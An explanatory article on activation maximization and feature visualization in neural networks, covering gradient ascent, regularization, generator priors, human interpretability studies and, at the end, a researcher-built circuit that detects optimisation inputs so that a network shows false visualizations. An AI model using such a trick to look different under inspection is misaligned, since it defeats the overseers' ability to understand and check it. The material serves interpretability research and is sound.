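# Searching for inputs that activate a neuron, feature or behaviour in a neural network

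## The question of which input activates a part of a network

Activation maximization is a way to find out what a part of an artificial neural network responds to. A program searches for an input, such as an image or text, that makes the chosen part as active as possible, and a person then studies that input for clues to what the part does. Researchers also use such searches before a language model's release to look for prompts that cause unwanted behaviour.

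A neural network takes an input represented as numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. The last layer outputs a score for each category in an image classifier, or for each possible next word in a language model. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. Anyone who has the weights can compute all the activations for a given input in one forward pass, which runs through the layers from first to last. No comparable procedure works backwards from a high activation to the inputs that cause it, so finding such an input requires a search.

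The first layer is an exception, because the input that most activates a neuron there can be read from the neuron's weights. The neuron multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has two inputs, with weights 3 and 4. Among all inputs of length 1, the pair (0.6, 0.8) gives the largest sum, 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, and that pair is just the weights scaled down. Without the limit on length, there would be no largest sum, since doubling the input would double the result. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009), the report that introduced activation maximization, notes that for images, too, the best input for a first-layer neuron has the same pattern as its weights. From the second layer on, a neuron's weights apply to the outputs of other neurons instead of to pixels, with non-linear functions in between, so the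 best input can no longer be read from the weights.

The difficulty remains even though the network preserves the information about its input. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different texts never give a language model of the usual design the same sequence of hidden states, the lists of activations that the model computes for each piece of text. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) applies this to GPT-2, a small older model. Its most thorough setting recovered 97.5% of 200 short prompts exactly, using only the last layer's hidden states. That method had hundreds of numbers to match for every piece of text, and together they fit only one prompt. With a single activation, an enormous number of prompts may produce a value of 4.2, while none may produce a value of 40. The search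 therefore tries to make the activation as high as possible, since there is no unique input to recover.

### What the search can aim at

The target of a search is the quantity it tries to raise. The simplest target is the activation of one neuron. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces the interest in single neurons to neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for edges at a certain angle. Neuroscientists call the pictures that make a cell fire its preferred stimuli. Activation maximization constructs preferred stimuli for artificial neurons.

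Many artificial neurons, however, have no simple description. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows an image-classifier neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars. Partly for this reason, researchers also study combinations of neurons. A direction is a combination that gives each neuron in a layer a weight and adds up the weighted activations. For example, with weights 0.6 and 0.8, two neurons with activations 2 and 1 give 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. A single neuron is the direction with weight 1 on itself and 0 on every other neuron.

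A layer has endlessly many directions, and most have no obvious meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies a list of candidates. It is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations, h, as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

z = s(W₁h + b₁),  ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Here s is a simple non-linear function. Training sets the weights W and offsets b so that the reconstruction ĥ is close to h while nearly all the entries of z stay at zero. Each entry of z is a latent, and its value is that latent's activation. Ideally, each latent stands for one recognisable feature. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) uses SAEs with about 16,000 latents per layer for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. In layer 25, one latent is active on words such as "bit" and "little", and another is active on text about magnets.

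*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), a set of test tasks for such searches, sorts latents by how often they are active, how many different words activate them, and whether they activate on one word or across a passage. A latent for the French language can be active through a whole paragraph, while a latent for a single rare word is inactive on almost all text.

The target can also be a logit, the score a network computes for each category or next word before it converts the scores into probabilities. Targeting the score can give a different result from targeting the probability. Olah and his co-authors note that the easiest way to raise a category's probability is often to make the other categories less likely, without adding much evidence for the category itself. One target in *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) is the gap between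 the score of a chosen next word, such as "dog", and the score of the highest-scoring alternative. The researchers had to exclude prompts that contained "dog", because the search otherwise tended to repeat the word.

Whatever the target, the search needs one number per input, but a network often produces several. A neuron in a language model has a separate activation at every position in the text. In many image networks, a channel applies the same neuron at every position in the image. The researcher must therefore pick a position or combine the values. Cardoso and his co-authors use the activation at the last position of the prompt, while others use the mean or the largest value. This choice can change which prompt scores highest.

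### Gradient, token, embedding and cross-entropy

If a neuron's activation on an image is 2.00, and brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises it to 2.03, the slope for that pixel is about 3. The gradient is the list of these slopes, one for each number in the input, and a single backward pass through the network computes them all. For a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels, the gradient has 784 entries. It predicts the effect of small changes well but large ones badly, because the slopes change as the image does.

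A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A model might split "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able". Each token has a number, but the number is only a label, so tokens 4,211 and 4,212 may have nothing in common.

The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, the token's embedding. In a toy model with two numbers per token, "cat" might have the embedding (0.9, 0.1) and "dog" (0.7, 0.3). The network can also compute with the point halfway between them, (0.8, 0.2), but no token has that embedding, so nobody can type it.

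Cross-entropy measures how predictable a text is to a language model. The model gives each possible next token a probability p, and the surprise of the token that comes next is −ln p. If two successive tokens have probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their surprises are 0.69 and 2.08, and the cross-entropy is the average, 1.39. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the cross-entropy, here 4.

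Researchers use cross-entropy as a stand-in for fluency, which is higher when cross-entropy is lower. On 12-token excerpts from the Pile, a large collection of text, Thompson and colleagues measured an average cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1, and they treat prompts below 6 as reasonably ordinary. Graham and colleagues accept values from 3 to 9, with a lower limit because very low values often come from one repeated word. They compared the measure with human ratings on a sample of texts and found a correlation of 0.94.

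### The search as an optimization problem

With a target f, which assigns one number to every input, and a set X of allowed inputs, the problem fits on one line:

x* = arg max f(x), over all x in X

"Arg max" means the input at which f is largest, not the largest value of f. Unlike training, which adjusts the network's weights to fit the data, activation maximization keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to increase f.

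The result depends heavily on the choice of the set X. The obvious choice is a collection of existing images or texts. Erhan et al. called that restriction needless and allowed any image whose vector of pixel values had a given length, including images no camera could have produced. For language models, X might contain every sequence of 12 tokens, or only those with cross-entropy below some threshold. Adding inputs to X cannot lower the maximum activation, but the added inputs may be unlike any the network receives in use.

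When the inputs are images, X is effectively continuous because each pixel can change by a tiny amount. The gradient shows which small changes raise the activation, so a program can start from any image and make such changes repeatedly. This search may not find x*, because the problem is generally non-convex and the search may end at a local maximum, an input that no small change improves although better inputs exist elsewhere.

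The number of possible text prompts of a given length is finite, so a best prompt of 12 tokens exists, and trying every prompt would find it. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 2.4 × 10⁵⁶ such prompts, and a machine that tested a billion per second would need about 10⁴⁰ years. A prompt also cannot be adjusted in arbitrarily small steps. The smallest change that keeps its length is to replace one token with another, and this may change the activation sharply.

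### Highest, typical and reachable activations

The formula specifies the input that gives the highest activation. People who study a network often want to know instead which inputs typically activate the target on ordinary data. People who test a network for safety may only need to know whether any input can push the target past a given level. It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

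A hypothetical neuron shows how much the answers can differ. In this example, someone runs a small language model on a million short texts and records the neuron's highest activation on each. They also know the true maximum over all 12-token prompts, which nobody could know in practice.

| Input | Number of texts in the million | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday sentences that mention a weekday | 20,000 | 1 to 3 |
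| Legal deadlines ("no later than Friday 3 March") | 40 | 5 to 6 |
| A jumble of legal words, brackets and "Fri" | 0 | 11 |
| All other texts | 979,960 | 0 |

The jumble activates the neuron most strongly, but plain mentions of weekdays make up 99.8% of the texts that activate it at all. Someone who saw only the jumble and the legal deadlines would describe the neuron wrongly, and someone who saw only a handful of everyday sentences would guess that its activation stops near 3. An activation of 8 is possible if any input counts, because the jumble reaches it, but not if only natural sentences like those in the collection count.

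The jumble's true maximum is 11, but for a real network nobody knows the true maximum in advance. If a search finds an input with an activation of 8.1, then 8 is within reach. If a hundred attempts all stall at 7, 8 may still be within reach, because every attempt may have ended on a local maximum. The best activation found so far is a lower limit on the true maximum, but it can't be used to work out how much higher that maximum is.

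Real neurons also respond to different inputs at their highest activations than at typical ones. One neuron in Pythia-12B, an open language model, reached 10.16 on a prompt that Thompson and his co-authors found by search. Activations above 5 almost always came from phrases such as "for example", but many other prompts brought the neuron up to 5. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a neuron in ResNet-50, an image classifier, that responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones.

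They also measured how much the most activating images contribute to a neuron's effect on the network. They set each neuron in turn to zero and recorded how the classifier's accuracy and error changed on 50,000 images. On average, the 100 images that activated a neuron most accounted for about 1.5% of its total effect. That is more than seven times an even share, but nearly all of the effect comes from the other images. Lower activations can also reveal faults that the highest ones don't. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) includes a case in which images from the middle of the range revealed a bias that the model had learned, but the most activating images did not.

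There are several ways to answer this question. One is to optimise an input, changing it step by step to raise the activation. Another is to scan a dataset and keep either the examples that activate the target most or a sample from across the whole range of activations. A third is to ask a capable language model to propose inputs. Graham and colleagues found that this can work when the context reveals the trigger, but that it does not reach the strongest activations. A fourth is to give the network's equations to a solver, a program that analyses all allowed inputs together. If the problem is small enough, the solver can prove that none of them reaches a given activation.

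## Gradient ascent on images

To find an image that strongly activates a target f, a program starts with random pixel values and runs the network forward to compute f(x). A backward pass gives the gradient ∇f(x). The program then moves every pixel a short way along its slope and runs the network again on the changed image:

x ← x + η∇f(x)

The number η sets the step size. If η is 0.01, a pixel with slope 3 brightens by 0.03 and a pixel with slope −2 darkens by 0.02. This loop is gradient ascent, and it usually runs for hundreds or thousands of steps.

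Erhan and colleagues stopped the loop when the activation barely rose any more. After each step they rescaled the image to the average length of the images in their dataset. They ran the search from nine random starts per neuron, on small networks that took 28 × 28 images of digits or 12 × 12 patches of natural images. Most starts led to roughly the same picture, which surprised them, because the search could easily have ended on nine different local maxima. On 20 × 20 patches, the starts no longer led to the same picture. They suspected the method had worked so well only because the smaller images were simple.

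Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a classifier trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They maximised a category's score minus λ‖x‖², a penalty on the squared length of the image x. They started from an image of zeros and added the average training photograph to the result. The pictures were recognisable, but a single picture often combined several aspects of a category's appearance.

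### Why the plain search produces noise

The simplest target is a linear neuron, f(x) = w·x. Its gradient is w for every image, so each step adds a little more of w until the random start no longer matters. For a fixed length ρ, the search therefore ends on the rescaled weights, the best input for any first-layer neuron:

x* = ρw/‖w‖

Replacing the fixed length with the penalty of Simonyan and colleagues makes the best input w/(2λ), which is the same picture at a different contrast. Neither limit on length makes the picture look more natural.

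The picture shows everything in the weights, including patterns that no photograph contains. Suppose an image is four pixels in a row, and a neuron has weights (3, −1, 3, −1). These weights are the sum of an even part, (1, 1, 1, 1), and a striped part, (2, −2, 2, −2). If neighbouring pixels in photographs are always equal, the striped part contributes zero on every photograph, so the neuron measures only brightness there. Yet the image of length 1 that activates the neuron most is (0.67, −0.22, 0.67, −0.22), which is mostly stripes. It gives an activation of 4.47, while an even image of the same length gives 2.

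Plain gradient training changes this neuron's weights by adding multiples of its inputs, so if the inputs contain no stripes, the striped part of the weights stays at its random starting value.

Near any one image, a deep network behaves almost linearly, with the gradient in place of w. Each step of the loop adds this gradient, including its stripes, to the image. The effect is large because images have so many pixels. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 numbers. If every slope has size 0.01, and the program changes each number by 0.01 in the direction that helps, the activation rises by about 15, but a viewer would barely notice the change.

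The network's design can add regular patterns to an optimised image. A convolutional layer slides a small window across the image. If the window is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, every second pixel falls under two windows and the others under one, so the gradient is uneven even if the network's weights are uniform. *Feature Visualization* describes this as an important source of the checkerboard patterns in optimised images, though not a full explanation.

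The optimised images still produce high activations. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) ran gradient ascent through a video model and a second model that predicts brain activity from the first model's output. The optimised image raised the predicted response of a face-selective brain area about four times as much as a photograph of a face did. But to learn how a neuron responds to photographs, a researcher has to change the search.

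### Penalties and random shifts

An image can be written as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the image and form large patches of light and dark, while high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next. The noise in optimised images is mostly high-frequency, so the oldest methods for reducing it target high frequencies.

One of them subtracts a penalty from the target, and the program maximises f(x) − λR(x). A common choice for R is total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels:

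R(x) = Σ |xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ| + |xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ|

In the four-pixel example, the striped image has a total variation of 2.68 and the even image has none. With λ = 1, the striped image scores 4.47 − 2.68 = 1.79, below the even image's score of 2. *Hypersolid* (2026) uses this penalty, with λ = 2, to find images that give a vision model the same internal representation as a chosen photograph. The search begins on a 28 × 28 canvas and enlarges it in stages to 224 × 224, so that large shapes form before details.

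The penalty assumes that neighbouring pixels should be alike, an assumption that doesn't come from the network. Edges also violate it, so the image produced for a neuron that responds to sharp edges will have softened ones. Blurring the image after each step has much the same effect and drawback. Some researchers instead use a bilateral filter, which blurs the image but mostly preserves edges.

Random transformations work differently. Before each step the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount, and it computes the gradient on the changed copy. Over many steps it maximises the average activation over all these copies. If the four-pixel image shifts by one pixel half of the time, with the last pixel wrapping round to the front, the neuron's average weights are

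½(3, −1, 3, −1) + ½(−1, 3, −1, 3) = (1, 1, 1, 1)

The stripes cancel, so the best image is an even one. In a real network, fine patterns that work only at exact pixel positions cancel too, while a large shape still works after a small shift.

At each of 2,560 steps, *Feature Visualization* shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. The response therefore has to survive these changes. That is a reasonable requirement for most objects in photographs, but it will hide a neuron's dependence on the exact position of a fine pattern.

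### Searching over waves instead of pixels

The program can also keep the same target but adjust a different set of numbers. In the four-pixel example, the image can be written as a times (½, ½, ½, ½) plus b times (½, −½, ½, −½). The activation is then 2a + 4b. Starting from zero, a step of size 0.1 gives a = 0.2 and b = 0.4, so the stripes grow twice as fast as the even part. If the program instead adjusts a and c, where b = c/4, the activation becomes 2a + c. The same step then gives a = 0.2 and c = 0.1, so b = 0.025 and the even part is eight times as large as the stripes.

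*Feature Visualization* does this for whole images. The program adjusts the image's Fourier coefficients, which describe it as a sum of waves, and scales them so that low frequencies change most per step. It treats colours similarly, because the red, green and blue values of a pixel in a photograph tend to rise and fall together. The typical balance of frequencies and colours in photographs is the information this method adds from outside the network.

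Rescaling coefficients does not move the maxima. With a length limit, the four-pixel search would still reach the stripes if it ran long enough. But in a deep network with many local maxima, rescaling can also affect which one the search reaches. Olah and his co-authors could not tell whether their method only sped up the search or also led it to different images. The pictures kept improving over very long runs, so the search had not converged.

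The recipe is still in use. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) applies it to SAE latents of an image network, with 2,048 steps and rotations of up to 15 degrees.

*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) gets a similar effect without Fourier coefficients. It builds an image as a sum of components, from a single pixel stretched over the whole picture up to a full 224 × 224 grid, and adjusts all of them at once. A coarse component changes many pixels together, so its gradient is the sum of their gradients, and fine patterns largely cancel in that sum. Fort and Whitaker maximised the match between an image and a written description, as measured by CLIP, a model that gives images and captions comparable representations. Plain ascent on pixels produced noise. Random shifts, added pixel noise and averaging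 over three CLIP models gave the images some structure, but they became coherent only when they were built as a sum of components.

Some of that coherence comes from adjustments to the target rather than from CLIP. For their gallery of examples, Fort and Whitaker added phrases about rendering and lighting to the target. They also subtracted a phrase about text recognition, because the search otherwise tended to produce pictures with the description written in them.

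#### Fixing the strength of each wave

Scaled Fourier coefficients work less well on newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used them to make pictures for all 1,000 categories of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. On average, the pictures contained far more high-frequency content than photographs. The researchers did not see this in older networks and suspect that scaling the coefficients cannot limit high frequencies in very deep networks.

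Their method, MACO, replaces the scaling with a fixed constraint. Every wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which says where its crests fall. MACO sets each magnitude, r, to its average over a large set of photographs and lets the search change only the phases, φ:

x = F⁻¹(r e^{iφ})

F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. In the four-pixel example, the phase of each part is its sign. If photographs have an even part of strength 1 and stripes of strength 0.1, the highest activation the search can reach is 2.4, at (0.55, 0.45, 0.55, 0.45). The stripes are still there, but they can't dominate the picture. Fel and colleagues left the phases free because people recognise objects mainly by phase.

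MACO needs only 256 steps and two random changes, a crop that keeps about a quarter of the image and a little added noise. The constraint and the random changes lower the activation it reaches. On one vision transformer, full MACO reached an average category score of 5.12. Removing the crops, the noise and a mask that hides unimportant areas raised the score to 11.7, but moved the pictures further from real photographs by both of the paper's measures.

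MACO takes its magnitudes from photographs, so it cannot show how a neuron responds to an image with a very different mix of frequencies. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that such an image may be needed to reveal a spurious feature, meaning one the network relies on even though it has nothing to do with the object.

### Letting a second network draw the image

A stronger constraint is to search only among images that a generator can produce. A generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator G that had learned to reconstruct photographs from the activations of one layer of CaffeNet, an early image classifier. The search adjusts the code y instead of the pixels:

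y* = arg max f(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

The gradient passes back through the classifier and then through the generator to the code, while the weights of both stay fixed. The search also keeps the entries of each new code within the range typical of real photographs, which noticeably improved the pictures. The pictures looked far more like photographs than earlier ones. They were best when the target network was CaffeNet itself, and tended to get worse as the target's design became less like CaffeNet's.

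A detail in the image may come from the generator or from the network being studied. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if the best image for "lawn mower" contains grass, the neuron has probably learned to use grass. But a generator trained on photographs could draw grass around a lawn mower simply because the two often occur together.

They partly addressed this worry by training three classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary categories and 1,000 altered copies. To make the altered copies, they cut the photographs into quarters and shuffled them for one classifier, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the photographs for the third. The same generator then produced scrambled objects, wrong colours or washed-out details for the altered categories, and mostly normal pictures for the ordinary ones. So the generator does not force every result to look like a good photograph. But the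 test covers large, deliberate changes, and can't show whether the grass in a particular picture comes from the classifier.

The researchers could check one finding from these images without the generator. When they optimised a sequence of frames for a network that recognises human activities in video, the frames did not flow into one another. They then shuffled the frames of a real video, and the network's classification barely changed, so it was largely ignoring the order of the frames.

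*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) uses no generator but draws even more directly on photographs. The program records the activations in several layers for a set of reference images, either photographs of a category or patches that strongly activate a neuron. It then adjusts a new image until its activations have a similar distribution, rather than maximising the target. To compare the two distributions, the program sorts both sets of values and matches them by rank. If the new image gives a channel the values 5, 1 and 3 and the references give it 0, 2 and 4, the pairs are 5 with 4, 3 with 2 and 1 with 0, and the loss is the mean squared difference, here 1.

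A picture full of repeated dog eyes would fail this comparison, because it produces many more high activations than a photograph of a dog does. For neurons inside the network, the program also weights each activation by its relevance to the target, so that the picture generated for a neuron that detects beaks does not include the grass behind a bird.

Görgün and colleagues made pictures for ImageNet categories and measured how often two classifiers assigned them to the intended category. One was the network used to make the pictures, and the other was CLIP.

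| Method | ResNet50, by the network itself | ResNet50, by CLIP | ViT-L-16, by the network itself | ViT-L-16, by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier coefficients | 21.3% | 6.7% | 25.3% | 1.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 44.3% | 3.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 99.8% | 68.2% |
| Real photographs | not given | 69.1% | not given | 64.8% |

The low figures in the first two rows are odd, since both methods maximise the score of the intended category, but a picture that raises that score can raise another category's score even more. The figures are also hard to reconcile with those of Fel and colleagues, who tested MACO pictures made from a ResNetV2 network on six other classifiers and found that 82% to 97% were classified as the intended category. The comparison with VITAL used different networks and smaller images, 224 × 224 rather than 512 × 512. MACO may be quite sensitive to such choices.

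A simpler explanation for VITAL's high scores is that its program starts from photographs of the category and copies their statistics, so its pictures should resemble the category. This makes the pictures useful for illustrating what already activates a neuron, but less suited to finding an input that the photographs do not contain. Tests with people are needed to show whether they learn anything from either kind of picture.

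### Choosing the target

The same loop produces different pictures for different targets. A neuron at one position in a convolutional network depends on only part of the image, so the gradient is zero elsewhere and the rest of the picture stays close to its starting noise. Maximising a channel's average activation over all positions tends to fill the picture with copies of one pattern. *Feature Visualization* used channels for most of its images. The DeepDream objective, the sum of a layer's squared activations, targets a whole layer, and maximising it exaggerates whatever the layer already responds to. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) applies one search method to both final and intermediate layers, in convolutional networks and vision transformers.

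A direction can combine what two neurons respond to. For example, adding a neuron for black-and-white images to one for mosaics produced a black-and-white mosaic. Sums can fail when one neuron is much easier to activate than the other. Nguyen and his co-authors found that a search for "bell pepper" plus "candle" could return only a bell pepper, so they penalized the difference between the two activations.

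Gradient ascent can maximize either a category's score, S, or its probability, p. The probability also rises when the scores of other categories fall. If "dog" and "wolf" both score 5 and all other categories are negligible, lowering the score of "wolf" to 2 raises the probability of "dog" from 0.5 to 0.95. Simonyan and colleagues tried both targets and got clearer pictures from the score.

The difference may also arise because a search that maximises p barely moves at first. The slope of p with respect to S is p(1 − p). If a classifier with 1,000 categories gives "dog" a probability of 0.001 on a noise image, the slope is also about 0.001. *Feature Visualization* leaves open which explanation is right, and notes that probabilities work well as targets when a strong generative model constrains the image.

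### Asking for several different images

A search returns only one picture, even when a neuron responds to several kinds of image. Restarting from new random images may not reveal the other kinds, as Erhan and colleagues found with nine starts. Other researchers start each search from a different kind of photograph, or group the photographs that activate the neuron and run one search per group.

*Feature Visualization* instead optimises several images together and adds a diversity term that rewards differences between them. For each image, the program computes a table G, in which the entry for channels i and j is the product of their activations, summed over all positions:

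Gᵢⱼ = Σ hᵢ(position) × hⱼ(position)

The table records which channels are active together but not where in the image, so moving an object does not count as a difference. The diversity term is the negative sum of the cosine similarities between every pair of images' tables. Two images with identical tables have a similarity of 1, which lowers the diversity term the most.

For one neuron, a search without the diversity term produced a picture with two eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron responds to the tops of dogs' heads. With the term, some pictures had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the common element seemed to be fur. Photographs from the dataset broadly supported that reading, including one of a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur.

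The diversity term also has drawbacks. It can add unrelated details, such as eyes, to a picture only because they make it different from the others. It also may not group images the way a person would. For a neuron that responds to balls, it produced several types of ball but did not cleanly separate soccer balls from golf or tennis balls. The researcher chooses how many pictures to generate, so four different pictures do not mean that the neuron responds to four kinds of thing.

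## Whether optimised images can be trusted

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well optimised images help people predict a network's response to other images. Participants saw the nine images that most activate a channel of Inception V1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet, and the nine that least activate it. They then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range, and had to pick the one that activates it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

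The reference images were either optimised images, made with the method from *Feature Visualization*, or photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with optimised images, 92% with photographs, and little more often than chance with no reference images. With photographs they also answered about 3.7 seconds faster and felt more confident. People can therefore learn something about a channel from optimised images, but they learn more from photographs.

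In a second experiment, 23 people scored 72% with optimised images and 91% with photographs. The score for optimised images was ten points lower than in the first experiment, so groups this small don't measure it precisely, but people did better with photographs both times. They also did better with photographs, by 73% to 64%, when they saw only one strongly activating image. People with experience of such networks did no better than lay people. Scores were only slightly higher for channels hand-picked as easy to interpret than for random ones.

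Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, because the participants were also tested on photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that such explanations are meant to show how a network handles natural images. That is fair if the goal is to understand ordinary behaviour, but the test doesn't measure how well people can predict responses to unusual inputs. The test was also deliberately easy, since the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of activation.

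### Features that always occur together

Optimised images should have an advantage when two features nearly always appear together in photographs. Dog eyes usually come with dog faces, so the same photographs may most strongly activate both a channel that responds only to the eyes and one that responds to the whole face. An optimised image for the eye channel could show eyes without a face, because adding a face wouldn't raise the activation.

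In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether optimised images help people predict how changing a photograph affects a channel's activation. They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered. In one copy, the square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation, which should be easy for anyone who knows what the channel responds to.

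The study tested 323 crowd workers and two of the researchers as experts. Fifty crowd workers saw each kind of reference image. Crowd workers were right 67% of the time with optimised images and 60% with no reference images. They scored 66% to 67% with ordinary photographs, with photographs blurred outside the important patch, and with a mixture of five photographs and four optimised images. The experts scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher. A participant who always chose the copy in which the main object was less hidden would have scored 63% without any reference images.

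Researchers often recommend looking at optimised images and photographs together, but in this test using both was no better than using either kind alone. The test was coarse, however, because Zimmermann and colleagues note that the square's fixed size and shape limit how precisely it can cover the part that matters. A large square can hide a dog's eyes and much of its face at once. Optimised images might still help with finer distinctions.

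Optimised images can also suggest a hypothesis that a researcher then checks on the network itself. If an optimised image shows only eyes, the researcher can cut the eyes out of a photograph, paste them onto a plain background and measure the activation. The measurement takes one forward pass and doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the picture.

*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) feeds a vision model a blank white image, raises the activation of one SAE latent, and has a language model describe the result. This avoids both photographs and optimisation, and a blank image has no background that could be mistaken for part of the feature. The intervention, called steering, shows how a latent affects later layers. But as *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) points out for image generators, it doesn't show which inputs activate the latent.

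### Tests on newer networks and methods

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether larger or more accurate networks have units that are easier to understand. It repeated the choice between two photographs with more than 1,900 participants and 767 units from nine networks. The networks had between 6.8 and 89 million weights, and their training sets ranged from one million to 400 million images.

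Accuracy with photographs was about 80% for all nine networks, and none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, by then almost a decade old. Optimised images were less helpful than photographs for every network, and tended to help less for more accurate classifiers. Part of that decline may be because researchers had mostly tuned the method for generating the images on GoogLeNet. The team adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network, but could not revisit every other choice.

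One of the networks was a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes, which are small changes to an image that alter a network's output. Its optimised images helped people significantly more than those of the ordinary ResNet-50. This would be expected if much of the noise in optimised images comes from sensitivity to such changes. Photographs were still far more helpful, even for this network.

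Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by using photographs from around the 99th percentile of activations instead of the most extreme ones in ImageNet. Accuracy fell close to chance with optimised images and dropped sharply with photographs too. The units' activations tapered off smoothly, without a separate group of very high values, so the units probably weren't behaving differently for photographs that activated them slightly less. The participants had learned to recognise extreme cases but had learned much less about the rest of the range.

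Better constraints on the search might produce more helpful pictures. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test of MACO, the method that fixes the strength of each wave in the image. The 174 participants saw two copies of a photograph with different parts hidden and judged which one would activate a category's output unit more strongly. The study compared the older Fourier method, two versions of MACO and a control group that saw no visualizations. Accuracy depended on both the visualization method and the network, and Fel and colleagues found the vision transformer the hardest of the three networks to interpret. No group saw dataset photographs, so the study cannot show whether MACO closes the gap that Borowski and colleagues found.

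Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL with MACO in a study with 58 people. Participants rated how well a picture matched a word and how well it matched photographs that strongly activate the same neuron. They also described pictures in their own words. VITAL's pictures were easier to understand. The match with photographs is weak evidence, because VITAL copies their statistics. The descriptions are a fairer test, because participants had no word or photograph to guide them.

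The most recent large test, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), studied SAE latents instead of single neurons. It analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people, who predicted where in a new image a latent would be active or described what it represented. Four general-purpose vision models, including CLIP, were less interpretable than conventional classifiers of the same size. Interpretability did not correlate with performance on any of the benchmarks. The study doesn't change the ranking of photographs and optimised images, because it compares networks rather than ways of showing a latent.

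### Inputs that real data never reach

An optimised image can be misleading even when the search works perfectly. The four-pixel neuron from the previous section had weights (3, −1, 3, −1), and every photograph in that example had four equal pixels. If the weights were (−1, 3, −1, 3) instead, the neuron would respond to every photograph the same way, because both sets of weights add up to 4, but the light and dark stripes in its optimised image would be swapped. Any weights of the form (1 + s, 1 − s, 1 + s, 1 − s) give the same activations on these photographs, so anyone who can edit the network can change the optimised image by choosing s.

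The same is possible in a real network because photographs make up only a tiny part of all possible pixel arrays. Training constrains how the network responds to photographs, and accuracy tests check only those responses. Gradient ascent usually starts from noise and may never come near a photograph. For example, one optimised image strongly raised the predicted response of a face-selective brain area, but *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* cautions that this doesn't mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

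#### A circuit that switches between two responses

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, exploited this freedom to build a network with false visualizations. They started with two existing units of Inception V1, one that responds to feathers, F, and one that responds to donuts, D. They then trained a small classifier, E, to output 1 for photographs and 0 for the images that appear during optimisation. Three more units combine these outputs, and one way to write their activations is:

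B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

The constant k is much larger than any normal activation, for example 100. On a photograph of feathers, with F = 8, D = 0 and E = 1, B is 0 and C is 8, so A has the same activation as the feather unit. Donuts in photographs have no effect on A. During optimisation, E is 0, so B equals D and C is 0. The gradient then comes only from the donut unit, and the search produces an image of a donut.

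The classifier was right on 99.49% of images it had not seen in training. When Geirhos and his co-authors added such circuits to every unit in the last layer, they could swap all the units' visualizations while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also produce a picture of the *Mona Lisa* by replacing the donut unit with a fixed filter.

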